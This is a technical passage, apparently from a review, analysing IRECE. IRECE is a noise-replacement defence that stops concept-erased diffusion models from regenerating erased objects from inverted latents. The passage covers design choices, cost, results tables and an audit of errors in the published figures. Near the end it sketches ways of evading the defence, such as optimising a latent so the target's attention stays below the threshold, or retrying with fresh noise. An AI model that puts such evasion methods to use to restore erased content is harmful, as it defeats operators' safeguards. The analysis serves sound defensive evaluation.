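Choosing among attention heads may also help. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion v1.4 by how often each responded most strongly to animal words rather than to words from 33 other categories. They then generated 100 pictures, each from a prompt naming one animal, and compared the maps with outlines from a segmentation model. The table gives the average intersection over union.

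| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat the full set at every threshold, but only by about 0.02 at the two lower ones. Park and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same 100 pictures. At a threshold of 0.4, both 20 and 40 heads did worse than all 128. An operator who selects heads would need to check the choice on new pictures for each target, and a badly chosen threshold can lower performance by more than selecting heads raises it.

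### Which model should supply the maps

Weng and colleagues describe this part of IRECE inconsistently. In the main text, the maps always come from the unerased model. In the supplement's step-by-step algorithm, they come from the erased model in the white-box setting and from the unerased model in the black-box setting.

Taking the maps from the erased model takes less compute because the server is already running it, but erasure may have destroyed the response that the module needs. Since UCE gives the target's name nearly the same key as its harmless substitute, a map for "airplane" may show where the substitute belongs. Receler doesn't change the original key matrices, so its maps should be less affected.

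Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that, in an unerased model, a word's attention is concentrated when its object appears in the picture and diffuse when the object is missing. They found the opposite pattern when they tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, with prompts that named the target. Attention to the target's name stayed concentrated where erasure succeeded, but spread over irrelevant parts of the picture where the object came back. With UCE, for example, attention for "horse" and "couch" spread into the background.

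If the same thing happens with learned embeddings and inverted latents, which Saha and colleagues didn't test, the erased model would produce its worst maps when the defence is needed. A tight map wouldn't help either, since it could come from an image where the erasure had already worked.

The published results suggest that Weng and colleagues may have used the unerased model throughout. UCE's white-box and black-box tests with an empty prompt start from nearly the same latents, because the edit hardly affects that prompt. If the algorithm is right, the two tests differ mainly in which model supplies the maps. Yet with IRECE, the average CRR was 54.5% in one setting and 54.7% in the other, and no class differed by more than 3.4 points. Maps from UCE's altered keys would probably have produced a larger gap. Alternatively, UCE's edit may do less harm to the maps than the formula implies.

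Keeping an unerased model available can require extra storage. With ESD, the server must store a second copy of every layer that the method trained. If ESD trained the whole U-Net, that copy is about 860 million parameters, or 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With UCE, the server needs to store only the original key and value matrices. With Receler, it can skip the added erasers for one pass instead of storing a copy.

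Keeping the unerased weights may create bigger problems than storage. An intruder who copies them gets the concept back in full, and an operator who erased the concept for legal reasons may not want to keep them at all.

A rule that depends on the setting is also hard to apply. If a service accepts finished latents or embeddings instead of inverting users' uploads itself, its operators can't tell from their values which model produced them, so they can't tell whether the white-box or the black-box branch applies. Taking every map from the unerased model avoids this problem and is the safer choice wherever the operators can protect their copy of that model.

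### Attention outside the object

Even an unerased model produces faulty maps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes attention maps as a useful signal of how a prompt affects a picture but "not ground-truth object masks". This has been a problem in image editing for years, because an edit that follows a faulty map changes the wrong part of a photograph.

In *Dynamic Prompt Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with inverted latents, the input for which IRECE matters most. They distinguished leakage into the background from leakage onto a related object. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attention for each animal's name also fell on the other animal, so erasing the dog with a mask made from its map would also damage the cat.

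They adjust the vectors of the prompt's nouns at every step until the maps overlap less with one another and with the background. They find the background with self-attention, which groups places by what they depict and follows the layout more closely than cross-attention does. *LocInv* (2024) instead corrects the maps with the output of a segmentation or detection model. Such a model needs a clear picture, and there isn't one yet at IRECE's step. But an editing service has the user's upload and could outline the target there before adding noise. That would work as long as the edit keeps the layout.

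IRECE may worsen leakage onto related objects because its detection prompt contains only one noun. When the prompt is "a cat and a dog", the image regions that form the cat can attend to "cat", but when it is only "dog", they have no better match and some of their attention may go to "dog". Adding the names of likely related objects to the detection prompt would be easy to try, but Weng and colleagues report no such test. Other modules replace the plain name with a vector optimised for detection, or with stored image patches.

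### Words that fit more than one thing

A map can also follow the word correctly but mark an object the operator didn't mean. Park and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, and it drew both the animal and a computer mouse. The map averaged over all heads highlighted both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. This is a single example, but it shows a use for head selection that the small gains in the table don't capture.

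Related words are hard to separate in cross-attention maps, even when each has one clear meaning. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects. When the objects belonged to the same category, such as a giraffe and a zebra, their masks had an average intersection over union of 0.467, compared with 0.229 for objects from different categories. Some of this overlap comes from pictures in which the model drew only one of the two objects, but the masks for related words overlapped more even when both objects appeared.

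CIFAR-10 has several such pairs, including automobile and truck, and deer and horse. An operator who blocks automobiles should expect the mask to cover some trucks, and should include trucks when testing for damage.

### A map doesn't show that the concept is present

An attention map ranks places in a picture by how well they match a word, so some place always comes first, even if the picture doesn't contain what the word describes. Suppose every number in the earlier example were ten times smaller because the picture contained no airplane. The highest sum would be 0.07, and a raw threshold of 0.4 would correctly give an empty mask, but a threshold at 40% of the highest value would still select the same five places.

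When Tang and colleagues displayed maps for punctuation, a comma's map had bright regions only because they had scaled each map to its own range. The underlying weights were weak.

If IRECE uses a relative scale, it disturbs at least one place in every picture, including pictures with nothing to remove. The tests of IRECE wouldn't show this, because they all started with pictures made from prompts for the target concept, and nearly all of those pictures contained it.

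A safer design would use two thresholds. The module would first compare the strength of the raw map with values measured on ordinary pictures that lack the target, and leave the latent unchanged if the map is no stronger. Otherwise, it would apply a relative threshold to find the outline. With maps from an unerased model, it could also check how concentrated the attention is, since Saha and colleagues describe diffuse attention as the normal pattern for a missing object. Both checks would need calibration at the step where the module reads the map, because early maps are broad even when the object is present.

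### Styles have no outline

A correct mask for a painter's style would cover the whole picture, because the style appears in the brushwork of the sky as much as in the figures. A local defence therefore loses its main advantage.

Descriptive words behave similarly. Tang and colleagues used the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and found that attention for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. They then held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and "wooden". The shed turned grey with the first word and wooden with the second. The broad map was accurate, because the word did influence the whole scene.

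Shi and colleagues report removing Van Gogh's style, but the first stage of their method changes the keys and values for the entire picture and needs no mask. They left styles out of their comparison of the method's stages because they think a style has no localised meaning. Weng and colleagues tested IRECE only on the ten object classes, so its results don't carry over to styles. A cross-attention mask is unsuitable for an operator who has to block a living painter's style.

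## Replacing the located region with noise

Once IRECE has a mask, it discards the latent inside it and puts random noise there instead. The erased model then carries on denoising and has to draw something new in the gap. Weng and colleagues write the replacement as

x_t* = (1 − M) ⊙ x_t + M ⊙ ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, I)

Here x_t is the latent before the change and x_t* is the latent after it. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and ξ is a grid of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent is unchanged where the mask is 0 and replaced with new noise where the mask is 1. Each position in the latent holds four numbers, and the same mask entry applies to all four.

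The module replaces all the old latent values inside the mask with noise. If it added noise to the old values instead, a weakened copy of the airplane would remain, and the network might restore it.

### The algorithm step by step

With the settings that Weng and colleagues published, a picture is made as follows.

1. The server takes a starting latent, which is either random noise or a latent inverted from a picture.
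2. The erased model denoises it for ten steps with the user's prompt.
3. At the eleventh step, t* = 781, the module makes the mask from the cross-attention maps for the target's name, with τ = 0.4.
4. It draws new noise and replaces the latent inside the mask.
5. The erased model denoises the altered latent at step 781, again with the user's prompt.
6. Denoising continues through the remaining 39 steps without further intervention, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

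The number 781 depends on the sampler. Weng and colleagues used Hugging Face's *DDIMScheduler* with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. By default, the scheduler spaces the timesteps evenly from the low end. With Stable Diffusion's offset of one, the timesteps are 981, 961, 941 and so on down to 1.

Other settings skip 781. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends "trailing" spacing, which visits 999, 979 and so on, going from 799 to 779. With 25 steps and the default spacing, the sampler goes from 801 to 761. The published algorithm acts only if t equals t*, so in both cases the module would do nothing and give no error. An implementation should choose the nearest step that the sampler visits and record that the replacement took place.

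### What fills the gap

The masked regions are still part of the full latent, so at every later step the network's convolutions and self-attention carry information into them from the rest of the image, and cross-attention brings in the user's prompt. The weights determine what the network generates from this information, so IRECE relies on the erasure already in the weights to keep the target from coming back.

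If the prompt is "airplane", an unerased model would probably draw another airplane in the gap, because the prompt acts on the latent for 40 more steps. In an erased model, the name usually produces something else, so the gap is more likely to fill with something harmless. Weng and colleagues don't report running IRECE on the unerased model, which would have shown how much of the protection comes from the noise and how much from the weights.

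Learned embeddings are a problem for this design because replacing the located region of the latent leaves the embedding in the prompt until the last step. An embedding fitted on the ESD model brought the target back in 91.1% of pictures that began as pure noise, and the replaced region is also pure noise. The surrounding image may weaken the embedding's effect somewhat, but there is little reason to expect a large benefit. Weng and colleagues report IRECE's results only for inverted latents.

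If the prompt is empty, what appears in the region depends on its surroundings and the model's weights. UCE's edit barely affects an empty prompt, so a UCE model should fill the region much as the unerased model would. Any protection then comes mainly from the loss of the old latent. ESD and Receler change the empty-prompt predictions more, which could help keep the target concept from reappearing.

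The image around the masked region can also bring the target back. Lu and colleagues cut out part of a picture of the target and had models with the target erased fill it in. Several completed the target from what was left. One, made with the Task Vector method, had resisted attacks that used learned embeddings but still redrew a recognisable *Starry Night*. Similarly, if a mask misses an airplane's tail, the model can use the tail to redraw the airplane.

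Adding noise can move a latent towards the target as well as away from it. In another test, Lu and colleagues added extra noise after every denoising step and, from several attempts, kept the picture most similar to the target. This brought back concepts that ESD and UCE had suppressed under plain prompts. The risk is probably smaller for IRECE, which adds noise only once and in one region.

In Weng and colleagues' published examples, IRECE removed airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks almost entirely, and replaced automobiles, cats, dogs, frogs and horses with other content. Weng and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is the amount of visible background. More sky can fill the gap left by an airplane, but there is little background to extend when a cat takes up most of the frame.

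Because ξ is random, the same upload can give different results, and a user who gets no airplane the first time can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. The server could compute the random seed from the uploaded file, so that repeating a request gives the same picture. A user could still change one pixel to get new noise, so the server would also need to limit attempts.

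### How well the noise fits

The network learned to denoise mixtures of a clean latent and noise in fixed proportions. Pure noise is close to such a mixture early in generation and far from it later. The proportions follow from Stable Diffusion's schedule, which Lin and colleagues give as

β_t = (√0.00085·(1 − i) + √0.012·i)², where i runs evenly from 0 to 1 over the 1,000 steps

ᾱ_t is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t. The table applies this formula to the six intervention steps that Weng and colleagues compared. Stable Diffusion scales its clean latents to a standard deviation of about 1, so ᾱ_t is roughly the share of the latent's variance at step t that comes from the picture.

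| Intervention step t* | Position among the 50 steps | Weight of clean latent, √ᾱ | Weight of noise, √(1−ᾱ) | Picture's share of variance | Denoising steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 | 1st | 0.076 | 0.997 | 0.6% | 50 |
| 881 | 6th | 0.131 | 0.991 | 1.7% | 45 |
| 781 | 11th | 0.208 | 0.978 | 4.3% | 40 |
| 681 | 16th | 0.308 | 0.952 | 9.5% | 35 |
| 581 | 21st | 0.424 | 0.906 | 18.0% | 30 |
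| 481 | 26th | 0.550 | 0.835 | 30.2% | 25 |

At step 781, the noise in the latent should have a standard deviation of 0.978, but IRECE uses noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is still right at every step, because the picture's share and the noise's share always add up to one. The replaced region lacks the picture's share, which is only 4.3% of the variance at step 781 but 30.2% at step 481.

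DDIM's formula for the clean latent gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose the network predicts the inserted noise perfectly, so that ε̂ = ξ. The estimate of the clean latent inside the mask is then

x̂_0 = (ξ − √(1−ᾱ)·ξ) / √ᾱ

This comes to 0.11·ξ at step 781 and 0.30·ξ at step 481. A real prediction won't be perfect, but the calculation suggests faint speckle at the published step and much stronger speckle at the later one, with fewer steps left to remove it. Scaling the noise down to 0.835 at step 481 would remove the speckle in this calculation, but the estimate would then be zero everywhere in the gap, and the network would have to build new content from a featureless patch halfway through generation.

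The inserted noise may also affect brightness. Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's training latents keep a faint trace of the picture even at the last noise level, where the clean latent still has a weight of 0.068. This trace includes each channel's average, which the model learns to use. Generation starts from noise that averages zero, so the model tends to produce images of medium brightness, even for the prompt "solid black background".

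At step 781 the clean latent's weight is three times as large. If the clean latent would average 1 in some channel across a gap of 400 positions, a properly noised latent would average about 0.21 there, while the inserted noise would usually average within 0.1 of zero. The network could therefore treat the gap as an area of medium brightness, and a patch of night sky might come out too light. This effect may be small, because Lin and colleagues studied whole pictures, whereas in IRECE the area around the gap also gives the network information about brightness.

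A better-matched replacement would mix the noise with an estimate of the background:

x_t* = √ᾱ·m + √(1−ᾱ)·ξ inside the mask

Here m could be the average of the clean estimate x̂_0 just outside the mask. This would add almost no computation, since the sampler already computes x̂_0, but Weng and colleagues did not test it.

### Choosing the intervention step

Weng and colleagues tested the six steps in the table at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and show the results as a grid of pictures without scores. The grid shows the direction of each effect, but not whether step 781 gives a lower concept reproduction rate than step 681, or how much the best setting varies between concepts.

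Replacing the region with noise too early disrupts the structure of the whole picture, which Weng and colleagues attribute to a latent that is "not yet sufficiently developed". If the replacement happens too late, too few steps remain to draw something new, which leaves seams around the region and traces of the target.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied the same model with the same number of steps in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's activations into recognisable features, and used the features to predict where each object would appear. After the first step, the predictions had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished picture. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the halfway point.

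They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. This worked in the first 40% of denoising, which they call the early stage. In the middle stage, it distorted the picture without moving the objects, although in one case a teacup turned into a book. In the last fifth, it changed only small details.

By Tinaz and colleagues' boundaries, IRECE's step 781 is in the early stage, and steps 581 and 481 are in the middle stage. This fits the seams and remnants that Weng and colleagues saw at late steps, since by then the layout is already set, with an object in that place. But Tinaz and colleagues changed features inside the network, not the latent, so their boundaries are only a rough guide to when noise replacement stops working.

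Starting at the first step also has drawbacks. *Inject Where It Matters* (2026), which adds a person's face to generated pictures, treats early attention masks as unreliable and uses a fixed blob in the centre of the picture until better masks are available. *TRACE* (2026), a method for changing a picture's style, starts at an intermediate noise level of 0.7. Higher levels risked changing the layout or the identity of objects, and very low levels limited how much the style could change.

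Inverted latents complicate the choice because they encode a finished layout from the start, so an undeveloped latent is a less convincing explanation for early damage. The cause could instead be a vague map that leads the module to replace the wrong places. Early changes also have more steps in which to spread to the rest of the picture. An operator could separate these causes by running the early steps with a hand-drawn mask. If the damage remained, the map would not be the cause.

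The best step for intervening also varies by model. *CAST* (2026) tracked how closely the predicted clean picture matched the prompt in three newer models. The match rose steeply, then levelled off about 11% of the way through denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. IRECE intervenes after 20% of the steps, which would be well past that point in SD3.5-Large and could be too late.

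IRECE also acts only once, so it can't stop the target if it starts to return later, say at step 600. *EraseSAE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from video models, recomputes its mask at every step and steers the prediction inside it towards a safe alternative. Noise replacement doesn't suit such frequent use, because each replacement destroys what the model has just generated and later replacements fit badly into the picture. A compromise would be to check the attention map again after a few steps and replace the region a second time only if attention to the target is still strong. The second check would need its own threshold, since the maps narrow as the picture forms.

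### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives a large mask, which can remove nearby objects, and a high threshold gives a small one, which can leave traces of the target. Weng and colleagues found both effects in their grid and chose a threshold of 0.4.

When the threshold τ is 0, every position enters the mask because attention weights are never negative, and the formula becomes x_t* = ξ. At step 981, this means ignoring the user's latent and generating a new picture from the prompt, which is a complete defence against anything hidden in the latent but makes editing impossible. At step 481, the network receives pure noise instead of a latent that should be 30% picture by variance. The row for τ = 0 therefore shows what happens without localisation and doesn't represent a realistic setting.

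The shape of the mask matters as well as its size. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) split the starting noise of four newer models into a coarse part and a fine part. Replacing the fine part left the early predictions close to those of the original run (cosine similarity 0.86 to 0.98). Replacing the coarse part brought the similarity to within 0.04 of zero, and the composition was lost.

This suggests that if a mask covers an airplane only in patches, the network may rebuild the airplane, because much of the coarse pattern remains between them. Filling holes in the mask and joining nearby patches before the replacement would make the mask solid. These tests concerned the starting noise of whole pictures, so the effect on a local mask would need to be tested.

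Operators can also widen the mask by one place on every side. A 20 by 20 mask would grow to 22 by 22, which adds 21% to its area. The extra ring covers wing tips and blurred edges that the threshold misses, but it also covers some background. Each place in the latent corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels, so even this small change shows in the finished picture.

A mask that follows the target's outline too closely can lead a model to draw something in the mask's shape. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) describes this as a common fault of models that fill gaps in photographs, and *OmniEraser* (2025) reports it too. Both works address it by training on masks of varied shapes. IRECE has no training, but it could widen and round off its masks to hide the outline. It also has the advantage that its network, unlike these models, does not receive the mask as an input. The network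 can detect the outline only through the difference between the new noise and the old latent, which is small at step 781.

The module leaves the area outside the mask alone at step 781, but that area can still change because every later prediction depends on the whole latent. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (Taghizadeh, Krumnack and Kühnberger, 2026) prevents this by holding the latent outside the mask to its original values during denoising. It then adds noise to the edited area again and denoises it. Repeating this reduced both remnants of the object and seams.

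A service that itself inverts uploads could use the first idea with little extra computation, because inversion already produces a latent for every noise level. The server could save the latents for the last 40 steps and copy them back outside the mask. At 16 bits per number, they take about 1.3 megabytes in total. This suits an upload that should stay the same apart from the target. If the user has asked for a new season or a new background, the saved latents would prevent the rest of the picture from changing as it should.

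Since the map changes during denoising, the intervention step should be chosen before the threshold. Testing different steps with hand-drawn masks on a few images shows when the model can still fill the replaced region cleanly. The threshold can then be tuned at that step by comparing the resulting masks with the hand-drawn ones.

### Running cost

*Multimodal Robustness Benchmark for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the work, calls IRECE "lightweight" in its abstract. Weng and colleagues give no timings, but the number of U-Net passes supports this. Guidance takes two passes per step, or 100 over 50 steps, and IRECE adds one pass in total, an increase of 1%. If the server skips the redundant pass when the prompt is empty, the increase is 2%. Drawing the noise and applying the mask take almost no time.

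The extra pass is somewhat slower than a normal one because fast attention code usually doesn't store the attention weights that the module needs. Storing them for all 16 cross-attention layers, each with eight heads and 77 text vectors, takes about 33 megabytes at 16 bits. Storing only the weights for a single-token name takes less than half a megabyte.

The unerased copy of the U-Net could add the most to memory use, at up to 1.7 gigabytes. CompVis, the group that released Stable Diffusion's code, asks for a graphics card with at least 10 gigabytes of memory, so the copy could fill about a sixth of the memory on the smallest suitable card. The text encoder needs no copy if the erasure left it unchanged, and the server can encode the target's name once and reuse the result.

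If the module checks each name separately, it needs one detection pass per target, so ten targets add ten passes, or 10%, to a guided run. The combined mask can also grow with each name, and with a relative threshold it can grow even when none of the targets is in the picture. Reading the map at every step from 781 onwards would add 40 passes, or 40%, for a single target.

### Diagnosing a bad result

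When a result looks wrong, the saved mask is the best place to start, because it shows whether the error is in the location or the replacement. The adjustments in the table are based on the ablation, the noise calculation and the work on object removal. Of these, Weng and colleagues tested only the changes to t* and τ with IRECE.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Output is the same with and without the module | The sampler skips t*, or the mask is empty because τ is on the wrong scale | Use the nearest step visited, and check the range of the summed map |
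| Part of the target remains, or the target regrows from a fragment | τ too high, or holes in the mask | Lower τ, fill the holes, widen the mask by one place |
| A neighbouring object disappears | τ too low, or attention leaks onto a related object | Raise τ, or add the neighbour's name to the detection prompt |
| The whole layout changes | t* too early, or the mask covers most of the picture | Intervene later, and set a limit on the mask's area |
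| Seams, speckle or a smeared patch | t* too late | Intervene earlier, or add noise to the patch again and denoise it |
| The patch is too light or too dark | The inserted noise averages zero | Mix in the average of the surroundings |
| A new object has the target's outline | The mask follows the target too closely | Widen the mask and round its edges |
| The background drifts | Later steps alter places outside the mask | Copy back saved latents outside the mask |
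| The target returns although the mask was right | Erasure in the weights is too weak, or a learned embedding keeps asking for the target | Strengthen the erasure, screen embeddings, or check the map again later |

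## Measuring what noise replacement achieves

With an empty prompt, IRECE reduces how often a target returns from an inverted latent by 43% to 62%. In most tests, though, the target still appears more often than when a user types its name into the same erased model. Weng and colleagues measured this by repeating their inverted-latent tests with IRECE switched on, using the same detector and 150 pictures per class.

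### Results on inverted latents

The table gives the average concept reproduction rate (CRR) over the ten classes, in per cent, first without and then with IRECE. The last column repeats each model's rate on plain prompts for comparison. Some of the published averages contain errors, so the table uses corrected figures, explained in the audit below.

| Erased model and setting | Empty prompt | "image" | "object" | Target's name | Plain prompt |
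|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, white-box | 92.9 → 35.1 | 70.7 → 31.1 | 55.7 → 32.3 | 57.5 → 44.2 | 26.5 |
| UCE, white-box | 94.9 → 54.5 | 74.7 → 37.3 | 47.9 → 32.0 | 91.2 → 47.5 | 18.5 |
| Receler, white-box | 94.4 → 42.2 | 77.3 → 36.0 | 56.9 → 35.2 | 61.1 → 31.9 (seven classes) | 15.0 |
| ESD, black-box | 57.3 → 29.0 | 40.7 → 23.4 | 53.1 → 36.0 | 39.5 → 32.1 | 26.5 |
| UCE, black-box | 95.2 → 54.7 | 58.9 → 33.4 | 36.9 → 26.0 | 34.7 → 25.7 | 18.5 |
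| Receler, black-box | 79.0 → 37.9 | 44.8 → 25.9 | 54.4 → 36.1 | 28.0 → 21.1 | 15.0 |

In the white-box setting with an empty prompt, the rate falls by 57.7 percentage points for ESD, 52.2 for Receler and 40.5 for UCE. These are relative reductions of 62%, 55% and 43%. The abstract understates this result as a reduction of "up to 40%", although about 40 points is the smallest of the three drops. The main text correctly gives more than 40 for every method.

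The gains are smaller when the prompt contains words. In the black-box setting with the target's name, IRECE lowers the rate by only 7 to 9 points, and erasure in the weights has already produced much of the reduction. An editing service would mostly receive prompts that contain words, for which the remaining rates are 21.1% to 47.5%.

Weng and colleagues conclude that IRECE "consistently restores robustness". If restoring robustness means returning a model to its plain-prompt rate, the claim holds only for ESD in the black-box setting. There the empty-prompt rate of 29.0% is within sampling error of the plain-prompt rate of 26.5%, and the rate for "image" is slightly lower. In the white-box setting, the empty-prompt rates for UCE and Receler are still nearly three times their plain-prompt rates.

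The UCE results also show roughly how much the noise achieves on its own. With an empty prompt, a UCE model behaves almost exactly like the unerased model, so its black-box rate of 54.7% is a fair estimate of the rate IRECE would leave on a model with no erasure. In the white-box setting, the three models start within about two points of each other, but ESD ends 19 points below UCE and Receler 12 points below. The weights probably explain most of this difference, though the masks may also have differed if the maps came from the erased models.

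### The spread between classes

The averages hide large differences. This table shows the white-box rates with IRECE and an empty prompt, with each class's plain-prompt rate in brackets.

| Target | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 24.0 (27.3) | 37.3 (36.0) | 26.7 (6.7) |
| Automobile | 62.7 (59.3) | 82.0 (44.0) | 74.7 (50.7) |
| Bird | 28.0 (10.0) | 48.7 (3.3) | 32.0 (2.7) |
| Cat | 42.0 (31.3) | 71.3 (9.3) | 50.7 (6.7) |
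| Deer | 20.7 (16.7) | 44.0 (7.3) | 31.3 (5.3) |
| Dog | 40.7 (22.7) | 70.7 (6.0) | 46.7 (2.0) |
| Frog | 50.7 (19.3) | 64.7 (14.7) | 54.0 (25.3) |
| Horse | 32.7 (18.7) | 46.0 (5.3) | 39.3 (8.7) |
| Ship | 40.7 (32.0) | 53.3 (30.7) | 46.7 (26.7) |
| Truck | 9.3 (27.3) | 26.7 (28.0) | 20.0 (15.3) |

With ESD, the truck rate falls from 90.7% to 9.3%, well below its plain-prompt rate, while the automobile rate falls only from 98.0% to 62.7%. The detector may explain this gap, since it probably accepts more kinds of vehicle as automobiles than as trucks. This is consistent with the rest of the benchmark, where the automobile rate is at least 44% in every test that Weng and colleagues published, with or without IRECE. The amount of visible background is a less likely explanation, since trucks and cars fill a picture in much the same way.

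For UCE, cat and dog are the worst results after automobile. The model draws a dog in 6.0% of pictures when the prompt asks for one, but a dog remains in 70.7% of pictures after IRECE has disturbed an inverted latent. An operator relying on the plain-prompt figure alone would badly underestimate the risk.

With 150 pictures, the 95% interval for ESD runs from about 6% to 15% for truck and from about 55% to 70% for automobile. The main reductions are too large to be explained by chance, but the few increases are not. For example, deer under the target's name rose by two points with ESD in the white-box setting, a difference of three pictures.

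These intervals assume that the 150 pictures are independent, which is optimistic. If the five prompt templates share their 30 seeds, "A photo of a dog" and "A picture of a dog" start from the same noise and may produce nearly the same picture. At worst, all five templates give the same outcome for each seed, so a class has only 30 independent results, and the uncertainty on a rate near 50% is plus or minus 18 percentage points instead of eight.

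### Errors in the published tables

Weng and colleagues publish the class rates without IRECE twice, once in a separate table and once beside the rates with IRECE. The two versions should match, but in the white-box setting, six of the twelve rows have a wrong average for the rates without IRECE.

| White-box row | Published start | Recomputed start | Published drop | Recomputed drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
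| ESD, target's name | 56.3 | 57.5 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| UCE, empty prompt | 90.7 | 94.9 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| UCE, "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| UCE, "object" | 45.7 | 47.9 | 13.7 | 15.9 |
| UCE, target's name | 86.9 | 91.2 | 39.4 | 43.7 |
| Receler, target's name | 70.0 | 59.7 | 33.9 | 29.2 (seven classes) |

For UCE, the class rates are the same in both tables and only the averages are wrong, probably because of careless copying. For the empty prompt and the target's name, using bird's rate with IRECE instead of its rate without IRECE gives exactly the published average. For "image", the published average is the same as ESD's. All four of UCE's changes for bird also lack their minus sign, so a drop of 42.7 points looks like a rise. The main text uses the correct starting average for the empty prompt, so the headline result is unaffected.

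The error in the ESD row comes from horse, whose rate without IRECE is 44.0% in one table and 55.3% in the other. Its rate with IRECE is also 44.0%, so the module appears to have had no effect on horses if the first figure is used. If the rate with IRECE is right, the true drop is 11.3 points.

Receler's row for the target's name is the only one that can't be corrected. Its figures for frog, horse and ship are identical to UCE's, before and after IRECE. The other table has the correct rates before IRECE, but no source has the correct rates after it. Without those three classes, the rate falls from 61.1% to 31.9%, which is the figure used above.

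The black-box table has smaller errors, which the published averages help to correct. Receler's ship figures for the target's name again repeat UCE's, but the published average of 21.07% is correct only if the true rate with IRECE was 12.67%, or 19 of 150 pictures. In UCE's "image" row, bird's starting rate should be 62.67% instead of 32.67%. The average with IRECE is correct only if 32.67% is bird's rate after IRECE was applied. Two other averages are off by less than 0.3 points.

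The finding that IRECE reduces CRR still stands, but anyone comparing a new module with IRECE should recompute the averages first, because copying UCE's published drops would understate IRECE's effect by up to four points.

### Inputs and attackers left out

Weng and colleagues present IRECE as a defence against multimodal attacks, but they report its CRR only for inverted latents. They give no figures for adversarial prompts, plain prompts or, most importantly, learned embeddings.

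The attacks were also not designed to evade IRECE. Weng and colleagues computed each latent by ordinary DDIM inversion and then switched IRECE on. A real attacker could work around the published intervention step and threshold. For instance, someone with the code could adjust a starting latent until the target's attention map stayed below τ at step 781 but the finished picture still contained the target. The hard threshold gives an optimiser no gradient, but a smooth approximation would. On a service that accepts only pictures, the attacker would have to make the same adjustments by altering the uploaded picture, which is harder but not obviously impossible.

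A fair test would let the attacker run the complete system, with the module on, for a fixed number of attempts. The score should be the share of targets recovered in at least one attempt, because a user who wants a forbidden picture needs only one success.

Three simple controls are missing as well. Running IRECE on the unerased model would replace the estimate from UCE with a measurement. Replacing a random region of the same size and shape would show how much the attention map contributes, since noise near the middle of the picture might remove many targets anyway. Repeating each picture with several draws of noise would show how much of the remaining CRR depends on the draw.

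### How far to trust the detector

GroundingDINO, the detector behind CRR, is known to return boxes even when the named object is absent. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, tested it on medical, agricultural and other specialised images with descriptions that matched nothing in them. It still returned many boxes, often with higher confidence than its correct detections, and even the nonsense phrase "lorem ipsum" produced several. They attribute this to the detector's training task, which is to match a phrase to a region that is assumed to exist. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) describes the same weakness in this class of models. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports replacing GroundingDINO with another detector, OWLv2, for one dataset because of false alarms, although OWLv2 missed more real objects.

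The weakness matters for IRECE because a successful removal produces a picture without the object named in the label, and false alarms on such pictures would make the module look worse than it is.

False alarms can't be constant, though, because Weng and colleagues report rates of zero for several of Receler's classes, so at their settings the detector can find nothing in a whole batch of pictures. Mumuni and Mumuni used unusual descriptions and low confidence thresholds, mostly around 0.2, which let more false alarms through. Weng and colleagues don't state their threshold. Mumuni and Mumuni's remedy, discarding boxes that cover a large part of the picture, would be risky here because a real cat or car often fills most of the frame.

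Detectors can also become less reliable on pictures from erased models. Wei and colleagues labelled such pictures by hand for four erased objects and compared the results with labels from three automatic systems. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across both.

| Automatic labeller | Unerased model | Average over three erased models |
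|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.368 |

Part of the fall may come from the prompts, since the unerased model received only prompts that named the object, while the erased models also received indirect descriptions. GroundingDINO was not among the three systems. Still, the result suggests that a detector's accuracy on clean pictures may not hold for damaged ones.

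An operator can correct CRR by labelling a random sample of the defence's own output by hand. Let s be the share of pictures containing the target in which the detector finds it, and f the share of pictures without the target in which it reports one anyway. Then

true rate = (CRR − f) / (s − f)

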